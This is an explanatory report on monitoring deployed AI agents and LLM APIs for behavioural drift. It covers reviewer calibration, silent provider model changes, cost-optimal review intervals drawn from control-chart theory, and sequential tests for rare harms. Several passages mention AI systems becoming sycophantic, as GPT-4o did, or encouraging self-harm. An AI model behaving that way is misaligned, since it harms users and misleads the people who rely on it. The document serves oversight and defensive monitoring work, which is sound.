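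The new reviewer's stricter scoring hid an improvement in the agent. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by 0.102 a month. Between the end of March and August 10, the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations. No single correction would have worked for the whole form, because the new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about delays, almost identical on conversation structure, and less likely to flag a critical failure. The researchers could measure these gaps only because both reviewers had scored the same batches. If the firm had replaced one reviewer with the other, nobody could have told the change of reviewer from a change in the agent.

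A new version of an AI grader is also effectively a new reviewer. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks for such changes. Its graders check short AI-written explanations of why the service recommends a title, and during live tests people rate about 300 of them each week. If graders and people start to disagree more, the graders need retuning. If the graders reject more first drafts for a sustained period, Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse.

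After accounting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent's reliability typically moved by 0.075 standard deviations a week. They then excluded the movement around the firm's three logged deployments to see how much movement was not explained by the records. The estimate was similar, at 0.086 standard deviations a week, with a 95 percent interval of 0.041 to 0.180.

Small weekly movements add up to growing uncertainty about the agent's current state. If each week's movement is random and independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. One week contributes 0.086², or about 0.0074, and five weeks contribute 0.037. Uncertainty in the last evaluation adds about 0.003, for a total of 0.04, whose square root is 0.20 standard deviations. The index changed by the same amount around the April 12 deployment, the largest change observed at any deployment.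 After about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that big had happened.

| Weeks since the last evaluation | Uncertainty in the index (standard deviations) | Uncertainty in the critical-failure rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 2.9 |

The five-week figure is rough because fourteen batches are too few to estimate the weekly change precisely. Across the 95 percent interval for that change, the evidence could become outdated after anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

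The calculation also assumes that the index wanders steadily, but it moved in a few steps. It rose around the April deployment, in late May, and around the deployments of late July. The late-May step was the largest, at 0.34 standard deviations. It came about seven weeks after the previous deployment, and nothing in the log explained it. When the researchers set that step aside too, the remaining data were consistent with no movement. Most of the measured movement therefore happened while the firm's records showed no deployment. If the firm had evaluated the agent only after deployments, it would not have learned of the agent's largest change until the second half of July.

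An old evaluation of such a system stays accurate for a while and then is suddenly wrong, rather than becoming slightly less accurate each week. In this case, the change was larger than the effect of a major deployment. It is hard to estimate how often this happens from one unlogged step in about 19 weeks, because chance could easily produce a single step whether the long-run average is one every month or one every few years.

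Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations for the unexplained movement, but they cannot distinguish among them with their data. Someone may have changed settings stored outside the code repository. The supplier of the underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. Or the mix of applicants may have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in May, and fewer applicants came through referrals from June.

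Critical failures, the measure closest to a harm rate, rose from 2.8 percent of interviews to 6.3 percent in early May, then fell to 2.5 percent by August. The April deployment thus coincided with a better average but a higher rate of critical failures, which a company that watched only the average would have missed. A recording fault may account for some of these failures, because a candidate who reconnected could overwrite the first part of the video. The failure rate also moved more gradually than the index, so some harms may not change in a few steps as the index did.

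The scoring form also missed whatever the reviewers disliked about a test version of the agent. Their overall impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in May and June, while their scores for the nine areas on the form barely moved. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar experience with GPT-4o, which is a reason to ask reviewers for their general impression.

From May to mid-September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This decline is some independent evidence of the improvement, but it doesn't show when each step happened. Because the study covers one agent at one firm, its method is easier to reuse than its five-week figure.

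### Changes behind an unchanged name

Companies that build on another developer's model usually access it through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. They choose the model by name, but the name may not identify a fixed version. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), when the provider changes something behind that name, the model can become less accurate, refuse requests it used to accept, or produce output that other software can no longer read.

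In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in that study, the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked again. A later difference counts as drift only if it exceeds this background level. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed. Two measurements cannot show when the reversal happened or whether it happened in one step.

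Finding the date of a change requires frequent measurements, which can be very cheap. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply and recorded these values. The values fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages from two periods. They shuffled the readings between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

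They ran this check every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, which are specific models at specific providers. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of them, or 15 percent. At Fireworks, a company that hosts models, each endpoint changed about 2.2 times a year, compared with 0.8 times at another host, Chutes. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

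These rates do not measure how often behavior changed in a way that users would notice. The check can detect a single step of extra training, but it can also react to new hardware or software that leaves the answers almost the same. It can't tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. It can be used on only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, because the rest don't return the necessary values. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that limit with a method that needs only the model's ordinary output, and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

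Providers could make much of this investigation unnecessary by publishing what they change. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation.

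### How soon a baseline expires

New models can arrive faster than a company reviews them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 about two months later, on April 16. Suppose a developer released a new model every two weeks and a product switched to each one. Reviewers at micro1 typically signed off on a recording about a week after the interview. At that speed, the product's baseline would be finished only about a week before the next model made it obsolete. The product would change models several times between quarterly reviews.

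However, a release affects a product only when the product switches to it. Zara ran on fixed versions, and Zhang and Esposito found that when the supplier launched a new model on April 23, the index moved by just 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of its movement around the deployment eleven days earlier. A company that chooses a dated version can decide when most baselines expire and plan a new evaluation for that day. It still has to measure in between, because the largest change in Zara's behavior came on a date nobody had planned.

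## How long should the gap between scheduled reviews be?

A company needs reviews at regular intervals between planned model changes. More frequent reviews let reviewers catch harmful changes sooner but take more of their time. The best interval minimizes the combined loss from time spent reviewing and harm done before a change is caught.

### The basic calculation

Suppose harmful shifts in behavior arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per week, and each does L dollars' worth of harm per week until someone finds it. A review costs c dollars and finds every shift that has occurred, and engineers then fix it immediately. If the company holds a review every h weeks, it spends c/h per week on reviews. A shift is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, so it runs for h/2 weeks on average. The weekly cost is therefore:

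cost = c/h + λLh/2

Lengthening the interval lowers c/h and raises λLh/2. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, so −c/h² + λL/2 = 0, which gives:

best interval = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose ten reviewers, who cost $300 each per day, read 1,000 conversations in a day, so c is $3,000. A harmful shift arrives every ten weeks on average (λ = 0.1) and does $60,000 of harm a week (L). Then 2c and λL are both 6,000, so the best interval is one week.

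| Interval | Reviews, per week | Undetected harm, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $21,000 | $429 | $21,429 |
| Half a week | $6,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 1 week | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 weeks | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 weeks | $750 | $12,000 | $12,750 |
| 13 weeks | $231 | $39,000 | $39,231 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only 25 percent. In general, multiplying the best interval by r multiplies the cost by (r + 1/r)/2. The company therefore doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, but it must avoid large errors. Quarterly reviews would cost more than six times as much as weekly ones.

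Because of the square root, the best interval changes slowly. If shifts became four times as frequent or four times as harmful, the interval would only halve. If a review cost four times as much, the interval would double. An automated check that found the same shifts for $3 a run should run about every five hours, so it makes sense for software to check throughout the day and for people to review weekly.

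When shifts differ in severity, the company adds up λL for each kind. Suppose a shift toward flattery occurs 0.09 times a week and does $20,000 of harm a week, while a shift toward encouraging self-harm occurs 0.01 times a week and does $420,000. Their λL values are 1,800 and 4,200, which again total 6,000. The shift toward self-harm affects the schedule more even though it is nine times rarer.

If engineers need a week to fix a shift after a review finds it, that week adds λL, or $6,000, to the weekly cost. This doubles the total but doesn't change the best interval.

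### Reviews that miss some shifts

Real reviews miss things. Suppose each one has a probability p of finding a shift that is under way. It then takes 1/p reviews on average to find it. The first comes half an interval after the shift begins, on average, and each further review adds a whole interval. The average delay is h/2 + h(1/p − 1), or h(1/p − 1/2), and the formula becomes:

best interval = √(c/(λL(1/p − 1/2)))

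If p is 0.5 in the example, the best interval falls from a week to about four days. Shifts last about six days on average instead of three and a half, and the weekly cost rises from $6,000 to about $10,400.

The lowest achievable cost depends on c multiplied by (1/p − 1/2). Raising p from 0.5 to 1 reduces the term in brackets from 1.5 to 0.5, so the company could pay up to three times as much for a review that never misses without raising that cost. Before adding review dates, it should therefore check whether a larger sample or better questions would find more problems.

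For a rare harm, p can be very low. If a shift introduces a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 9.5 percent chance of containing a case. The best interval is then about a day and a half, and the weekly cost is nearly $27,000. The money would usually be better spent on reading the conversations that an automated check scores highest.

The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the shift. It doesn't apply if the reviews never measure the behavior in question, as when OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy.

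### Origins in factory inspection

The calculation comes from manufacturing. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan published a method for running a control chart at the lowest cost. *Duncan's model for X̄-control charts* (Mortarino, 2009) restates it in full. In this model, a machine makes parts whose average size is on target until a fault shifts the average by a known amount. Every h hours, an inspector measures n parts and plots their average. If that average falls outside the chart's limits, a search for the fault begins.

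Duncan added up the costs of a whole cycle, from a machine in good order to a completed repair. They include sampling, false alarms, repairs and the income lost while the machine makes worse parts. Duncan divided the total by the average length of a cycle to get a cost per hour, then chose the interval, the sample size and the chart's limits together to minimize it. The delay before an alarm is very slightly longer than the h(1/p − 1/2) above, because Duncan allowed only one fault at a time, so the average fault begins a little before the middle of an interval.

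Mortarino calculated the lowest achievable cost for 256 combinations of Duncan's inputs, setting each input to a low or a high value. Running with a fault cost either 50 or 100 an hour. Increasing the time needed to find and repair a fault from 3 to 20 hours raised the lowest cost by about 15 an hour on average, while increasing either of the two sampling costs tenfold raised it by less than 2. The values were chosen for a factory, so the figures don't apply to chatbots, but they are another example of slow repair costing far more than frequent checking.

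In 1986 Lorenzen and Vance proposed a general formula meant to cover every kind of control chart and to let the user specify whether production stops during the search and the repair. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) showed that the formula is wrong for charts that combine each sample with earlier ones. In the paper's simulations, the formula's cost estimates were off by up to 20 percent. The formula remains correct for charts that judge each sample separately, as the simple formula above does with reviews.

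In these models, a shift is usually assumed to be as likely next week as it was last week, however long the system has been running. Wang and Lee (2012), in *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes*, note that researchers make this assumption largely because it keeps the mathematics manageable. Lorenzen and Vance defended it for complex systems whose many parts fail independently. An AI product has many such parts, including prompts, servers and outside suppliers, but the risk of a shift also jumps on release days.

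### Gradual drift

When behavior wanders gradually, there is no single moment at which a fault begins. The company instead becomes less certain of the system's current state with each week since the last review. Zhang and Esposito derive the best interval for this case:

best interval = √(2c/(κq))

Here q is the variance added each week to the system's reliability by changes the company's records don't explain, and κ converts that variance into money. κ is half the cost of a failure, multiplied by the number of sessions a week and by the curvature of the failure probability, which measures how much faster failures increase as reliability gets worse.

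Curvature matters because a decline can do more damage than an equal improvement prevents. Suppose 5 percent of sessions fail now, but 3 percent would fail if reliability were one step better and 9 percent if it were one step worse. If the company doesn't know whether reliability has risen or fallen by a step, it should expect 6 percent to fail, one point more than if nothing had changed. At 50,000 sessions a week and $10 per failure, that extra point costs $5,000 a week, which is κ. If reliability typically moves by half a step a week, q is 0.5², or 0.25. If each review costs $3,000, the best interval is √(6,000/1,250), or a little over two weeks.

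The formula has the same form as the one for sudden shifts because the expected loss grows in the same way. After s weeks without a review, undetected shifts cause an average loss of λLs a week, and uncertainty from drift causes a loss of κqs a week. Averaging either loss over an interval of h weeks replaces s with h/2.

Zhang and Esposito's formula holds under several conditions. Each review's measurement error must be small compared with how far reliability drifts between reviews. The cost of acting on a wrong estimate must grow with the square of the error. Engineers must be able to make repairs as large as needed, at the same cost per unit of repair. The researchers call the result a monitoring rule rather than a full solution, since real repairs are costly and engineers' time is limited. They didn't calculate the best interval for Zara, the interviewing agent they studied, because they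 didn't know what a batch of reviews or a loss of reliability cost the firm.

### Moving the date of the next review

A company can also use the latest result to set the time of the next review. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, studied charts where the wait before the next sample is short if the latest one is close to the alarm limit, and longer if it is near the target. They found these charts substantially more efficient than charts with fixed intervals.

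Suppose 5 percent of reviews look worrying when nothing has changed. After a moderate shift, 20 percent of reviews raise an alarm, 50 percent look worrying and 30 percent look normal. With weekly reviews, the company takes 31.5 days on average to raise the alarm. If it instead waits only two days after a worrying review and a little over seven after a normal one, it does the same number of reviews when nothing has changed. The average delay still falls to about 19.5 days, because the reviews are concentrated in the weeks when something may be wrong.

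Amin and Miller (1993) note in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* that earlier theoretical work found this advantage for all but very large shifts. A very large shift will usually trigger an alarm at the next review anyway. Frequent switches between intervals complicate the work, and *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* offers rules for switching less often. A company could handle the switches by reserving reviewers for a second session two days after each review and canceling that session if the review's result is normal.

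The interval should also change if shifts become more or less common. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), uses Duncan's model to switch between a few convenient intervals when the rate of shifts appears to have changed. Such switches are rare because the interval depends on the square root of the rate, so the rate must quadruple before a fortnightly schedule should become weekly.

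Releases are a special case because the company knows their dates. Zhang and Esposito suggest evaluating the system after each deployment as a matter of routine and using only the unexplained movement to set the regular interval. To see how much timing matters, suppose the chatbot has a release every two weeks and 15 percent of releases bring a harmful shift. That accounts for 0.075 of the 0.1 shifts per week, and the other 0.025 arrive at random. The company holds one review every two weeks, and reviews find everything:

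| Timing of the fortnightly review | Reviews, per week | Undetected harm, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after each release | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| On dates unrelated to releases | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| Just before each release | $1,500 | $10,500 | $12,000 |

Reviewing just after each release costs half as much as the weekly schedule in the first example, and a quarter as much as holding the same reviews just before each release. In practice, reviewers need to wait for enough conversations to accumulate, and some harms take weeks to appear. The example also depends on most shifts happening at releases, which was not true of Zara.

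If releases are irregular, the company can decide for each one whether to add a review. An extra review is worth doing if the chance of a harmful shift, multiplied by L and by the time until the next scheduled review, exceeds c. With half a week to go, the chance would have to be above 10 percent.

### When nobody can price the harm

Few companies know L, and factories have had the same difficulty with Duncan's model. According to *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997), none of the analytical methods for designing charts economically had found wide use in practice. *A unified approach to the economic aspects of statistical quality control* attributes this partly to cost models that practitioners often find too complex. Ho (2023) teaches students in *Shewhart control chart* that the interval is usually arbitrary.

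Rough figures are still useful, because the cost changes little near the best interval. If a company's estimate of L or λ is wrong by a factor of four, its interval is wrong by a factor of two and its costs are 25 percent above the minimum. Even a tenfold error raises them by only 74 percent. If the company knows only that harmful shifts arrive somewhere between once a month and once every three years, the best interval in the first example is between about four days and four weeks, which still rules out quarterly reviews.

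Mortarino describes a 1976 study by Chiu, which found that input errors mattered most when they were in the size of the shift or in the average and spread of normal measurements. A company with little time is therefore better off measuring normal behavior carefully than refining its cost estimates. Simpler models also help, and *Economic models and process quality control* (1986) presents one that needs only five inputs from the user.

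Another approach is to work backwards from an existing schedule, since every schedule implies a value of L even if nobody chose one. A company that spends $3,000 on a review every 13 weeks, and expects a harmful shift every ten weeks, is acting as if each shift caused about $355 of harm a week (L = 2c/(λh²)). Its managers may not be able to estimate L directly, but they can probably say whether $355 is absurd.

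The same can be done for Zara. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 for each fortnightly batch. At the drift rate Zhang and Esposito estimated, a fortnight is the best interval if κ is about $240,000. An error of 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the change around the April deployment, would then cost 0.04 × $240,000, or nearly $10,000 a week. The firm ran roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, so this is 11 to 30 cents per interview. Its managers could judge whether that is reasonable.

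Zhang and Esposito used a similar test to ask whether the whole program was worth funding. In September 2026, candidates filed 428 fewer interview-related support tickets than they would have if the ratio of those tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If handling a ticket costs $100, the program covers its reviewers' pay if it caused 18 percent of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it must have caused 73 percent. They caution that the reduction was much smaller when averaged over June to September, and that the calculation counts the reviewers' pay but not the engineers' time.

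### False alarms

In 1986 the statistician William Woodall objected that charts designed to minimize cost can be slow to detect small shifts and can raise too many false alarms, prompting staff to adjust a process that was working. The simple formula can include the cost of false alarms. If each review has probability α of raising a false alarm, and each false alarm costs T to investigate, a review effectively costs c + αT. With a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and $10,000 per investigation, the best interval in the first example rises from seven days to eight.

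That calculation leaves out how false alarms affect people's trust. Baudin (2024), in *True And False Alarms in Quality Control*, points out that when a factory makes real faults rare, false alarms continue at the same rate until nobody believes an alarm. With a review every eight days, the company in the example has four or five false alarms a year and about five real shifts. If better engineering cuts real shifts to one every two years, false alarms outnumber them by about nine to one. Recalculating the interval lengthens it to about 26 days and cuts false alarms to one or two a year, but that is still nearly three for every real shift.

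Simpson and Keats, in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, answer Woodall by looking for better designs that cost little more than the cheapest one. In an example based on iron castings, spending 1.3 percent more than the minimum raised the average number of samples between false alarms from 394 to 736. Detecting a real shift took an average of 4.7 samples instead of 7.0. But they applied the Lorenzen–Vance formula to a chart that combines samples, and Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi later found the formula unreliable for charts of that type, so a difference of 1.3 percent is too small to trust. Their general point doesn't depend on that formula. In the simple model, making the interval 50 percent longer than the best one raises the cost by only 8 percent, so a company can often reduce false alarms at little extra cost.

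Later researchers have changed the method to account for the objection. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, minimize cost and detection time together, subject to a limit on false alarms. This gives managers a set of options, though the researchers too use the Lorenzen–Vance formula on a chart that combines samples.

### Harms too grave to average

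Some delays can be much longer than the average. In the example where reviews find half of all shifts, the company reviews every four days and shifts last six days on average. The first four reviews miss one shift in 16, and one in 20 lasts longer than about 18 days. If the AI is encouraging suicide, the company may consider delays this long unacceptable whatever the average cost.

It can then limit the delay instead of putting a price on the harm. Simpson and Keats describe a 1992 proposal by McWilliams to cap the 95th percentile of fault duration, which only one fault in 20 exceeds. When reviews find half of all shifts, this percentile is 4.4 intervals. Limiting it to a week requires a review every 1.6 days and raises the weekly cost from about $10,400 to $15,200. If reviews found every shift, one a week would meet the same limit. These better reviews would be the cheaper option if they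 cost up to about $12,000 each.

A company can apply such a limit only to its most serious harms. *Economic Design of Control Charts with Different Control Limits* calculates the costs of charts with separate limits and responses for different kinds of fault. For a chatbot, this could mean supplementing the continuous automated check with a small daily review of conversations about self-harm and a broader weekly review of everything else.

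Woodall also objected that accepting an economic level of defects conflicts with the philosophy of W. Edwards Deming, a leading quality control expert who held that factories should tolerate no defects. Simpson and Keats replied that costs and time still need managing, and that Deming himself developed a cost model for inspection. Even a company that accepts no level of harm has a limited number of reviewers, and they can't use the same day to review two different harms.

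### Reviews that lead to no repair

All the formulas assume that finding a shift ends it. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value, however often the company repeats it, if the company can't adjust its repairs to what the evaluation finds. The company then loses whatever it spent on evaluating, whether its engineers have no time for repairs or have fixed their repair schedule in advance.

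However, being able to make more repairs doesn't always make reviews more valuable. Reviews are most valuable when engineers can fix some faults but have to choose which. Zhang and Esposito give an example with two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and costs 10, while each repair costs 1. If engineers can make only one repair, they gain 4 on average by guessing and 9 by knowing which fault is real, so the information is worth 5. If they can make two repairs, they can fix both without knowing which is real and gain 8, so the information is worth only 1.

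At Zara's firm, findings arrived about every two weeks, but engineers changed the production system's behavior only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, but note that bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding, and code changes were no more common in the week after reviewers signed off than chance would predict. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the reviews had led to any of the improvement. They recommend recording which finding prompted each change when the change is made.

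The timing of repairs can also make some reviews redundant. Suppose a company ships fixes every four weeks, can't act in between, and spends $3,000 on each review. Weekly reviews would cost $12,000 over the four weeks. A single review just before engineers choose the next fixes would cost $3,000 and lead to the same repairs on the same day, provided the fixes are quick to write. A company that can withdraw a faulty version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, has more to gain from reviewing just after each release.

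## When should an automated check call for a review early?

Between scheduled reviews, an automated check produces regular measurements, such as the share of conversations it flags each day. These measurements rise and fall by chance, so a company needs a rule for when a high one justifies an early review. Control charts provide such rules, and the types of chart differ in how they combine new measurements with earlier ones.

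### Three kinds of control chart

The *Shewhart chart*, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart, judges each measurement separately. Its limits are usually three standard errors above and below the normal average. For a share p in a sample of n conversations:

limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a check normally finds flattery in 50 of 1,000 random conversations a day, as in the first section's example, the limits are about 29 and 71. If flattery doubles, the check will almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. If flattery rises only to 60 conversations a day, the count passes the upper limit about one day in 12, so the alarm takes about 12 days on average.

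The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) combines today's measurement x with the previous average z:

new z = w·x + (1 − w)·(previous z)

With w = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20 percent, yesterday's has 16 percent, and the one before that has 12.8 percent. Averaging smooths out much of the chance variation, so the limits can be tighter, at about 43 and 57 in the flattery example.

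The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) adds up the excess over normal:

new S = max(0, previous S + x − normal average − K)

The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold H. K is half the increase that the company wants to detect quickly. If the company wants to catch a rise from 50 to 60, K is 5, so an average day at the higher level adds 5 to S and an average day at the normal level subtracts 5. A second sum can track decreases.

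Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of measurements before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives these values:

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (w = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 370 | 465 | 465 |
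| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The Shewhart chart detects large changes slightly faster than the other two, but they detect small, lasting changes much faster. The Shewhart chart is also usually better at catching a brief spike, such as one bad afternoon. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) therefore recommends using the Shewhart chart together with one of the others.

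The choice of control chart can greatly affect how soon a check detects a problem. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would at first have added at most about eight poor conversations to a normal daily count of 50. A Shewhart chart would need about three weeks to detect that increase, and a CUSUM chart about eight days.

### A budget for false alarms

A chart with an average run length of 370 raises a false alarm about once a year if it receives one measurement a day, but about every 15 days if it receives one an hour. A company may also run separate charts for each harm, language and product. The total number of false alarms per month is:

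false alarms = number of charts × measurements per month / average run length

To limit 30 daily charts to one false alarm a month in total, each chart needs an average run length of 900 measurements. On a Shewhart chart, this widens the limits from 3 to about 3.3 standard errors. With hourly measurements, the required average run length rises to 21,600 and the limits widen to about 4.1 standard errors.

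Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research uses an average run length of 200 or 370, but they say the choice should depend on how serious the consequences of false and missed alarms are. They cite a study of mosquito counts that allowed one false alarm every ten years, whether the data were yearly or monthly.

The previous section's example suggests an upper limit for the false-alarm budget. In that example, an extra review half a week before the scheduled one was worthwhile if the chance of a harmful shift was above 10 percent, so more than one alarm in ten must be real. With about five real shifts a year, the company could accept nearly four false alarms a month. A limit of one a month would do less damage to reviewers' trust, and would still mean more than two false alarms for every real one.

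Large monitoring programs need very strict limits to avoid frequent false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 language model endpoints every hour, making more than 4,500 comparisons a day. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, an upper limit of three standard deviations would produce about six false alarms a day. The researchers instead reported a change only when their test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

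Neither this check nor the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows whether a model's answers have become worse. If either check detects a change, a company can immediately run its automated behavioral tests and call reviewers only if the test results have changed too.

### A chart for a rare harm

If a harm normally occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, a daily sample of 1,000 usually contains zero, one or two cases. Instead of charting these small counts, a company can update a CUSUM after every conversation. Suppose it wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 0.3 percent. The amount to add for each conversation is the logarithm of how much likelier that conversation is at the higher rate:

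- A harmful conversation is three times as likely, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.1.
- A harmless conversation has a probability of 0.997 instead of 0.999, so it adds ln(0.997/0.999), or about −0.002.

The sum never falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches 4.6, about ln 100. At that point, the conversations since the sum was last at zero are about 100 times as likely at the higher rate as at the normal one.

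At the normal rate, a harmful case arrives every 1,000 conversations on average and adds 1.1 to the sum. The harmless conversations in between subtract about 2 in total, so the sum keeps returning to zero. When 0.3 percent of conversations are harmful, the sum rises by an average of 0.003 × 1.1 − 0.997 × 0.002, or about 0.0013 per conversation. At that pace, it would take roughly 3,500 conversations to reach 4.6. The actual average is about 3,100, because the sum can't fall below zero after a run of harmless conversations.

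When the rate stays at 0.1 percent, the chart raises a false alarm about every 153,000 conversations, or about every five months at 1,000 sampled conversations a day. At that volume, it detects a real rise after about three days. Raising the threshold by 1.8 makes false alarms about six times rarer but adds only about 1,400 conversations to the detection delay. With the higher threshold, thirty such charts would together produce about one false alarm a month.

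A Shewhart chart set to signal at five or more harmful cases a day would give a false alarm every nine months and take 5.4 days to detect the rise. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would detect it in about 3.5 days.

These figures assume that someone labels every sampled conversation correctly. If software does the labeling with 90 percent recall and 99.9 percent specificity, the share it flags rises only from 0.19 to 0.37 percent, and detecting the rise at the same threshold takes about twice as many conversations. But the software can check all one million daily conversations. With the threshold at about 9.5, the company would have one false alarm a month and detect the rise after about 13,000 conversations, or 20 minutes of traffic, so almost all the remaining delay would come from people.

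With so much data, a chart can also detect changes too small to matter. Zwetsloot and colleagues criticize researchers' usual assumption that a chart should detect every change as soon as possible. They recommend asking the people who run the process which changes matter, then widening the limits or raising K to ignore the others.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

If a company instead runs an ordinary significance test every week and calls reviewers whenever the result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, its overall chance of a false alarm will be higher than 5 percent, because that figure applies to a single test. With fresh data each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. If each test uses all the data so far, the tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly, but it is still about 19 percent after ten equally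 spaced tests and keeps growing as long as the testing continues.

Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. One method, called *alpha spending*, sets a total false-alarm probability, α, and divides it among a planned number of tests, T. *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) gives two common ways to do this, where α(t) is the share spent by test t:

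Pocock: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t/T)

O'Brien–Fleming: α(t) = 2(1 − Φ(z/√(t/T)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.96 when α is 5 percent. Halfway through a year of weekly tests, the Pocock formula has used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, and O'Brien–Fleming has used only 0.6. Safety monitoring has mostly used the Pocock formula, which makes an early alarm easier to trigger. Studies of whether a treatment works often use O'Brien–Fleming.

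Alpha spending requires a planned end, which a chatbot's monitoring doesn't have, but *anytime-valid* tests don't need one. Suppose the company starts with 1 and multiplies it by 3 for each harmful conversation and by about 0.998 for each harmless one. If the harm rate is still 0.1 percent, the expected value of this product stays at 1, because 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 ≈ 1. The chance that the product ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent, however long the company monitors. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) applies this approach to medical trials, where researchers can keep adding patients indefinitely without using up the false-alarm allowance.

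The logarithm of this product is the CUSUM above without its floor at zero. The floor matters when a harm begins late. After 100 safe days with 1,000 conversations each, the sum without a floor would average about −90. If the rate then tripled, that sum would take about 73 more days to reach 4.6, while the CUSUM would take three. The anytime-valid test suits checking whether a release has been worse since its first day. For harms that may begin on any day, the CUSUM is suitable, but it will eventually raise false alarms.

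### Testing often while reading selectively

Vaccine safety researchers have used sequential tests for years. Many use the *maximized sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), which doesn't require them to choose a raised rate such as 0.3 percent in advance. It uses whichever higher rate best fits the data. If c cases occur when μ were expected, and c is larger than μ, the test statistic is:

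μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

When 20 cases occur and 10 were expected, the test statistic is about 3.9. The researchers raise an alarm when it passes a threshold calculated for the whole surveillance period.

*Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post‐market drug and vaccine safety surveillance* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2015) proves that for any plan that tests at intervals, there is a continuous testing plan that performs better. It concludes that safety systems should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

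A conference workshop by Maro, Fireman and colleagues (2018), *Sequential and SequentialDesign*, shows the size of the benefit. Every plan in their comparison has a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

| Number of tests | Average events before an alarm, if risk has doubled | Events needed to finish without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 78 | 78 |
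| Two | 57.5 | 84 |
| Four | 50.4 | 92 |
| Continuous | 44.2 | 112 |

Continuous testing detects a doubled risk after 43 percent fewer events than a single test does, but when there is no alarm, researchers must monitor for longer before they can stop. The longer wait matters less to a company that has to monitor its product for as long as people use it.

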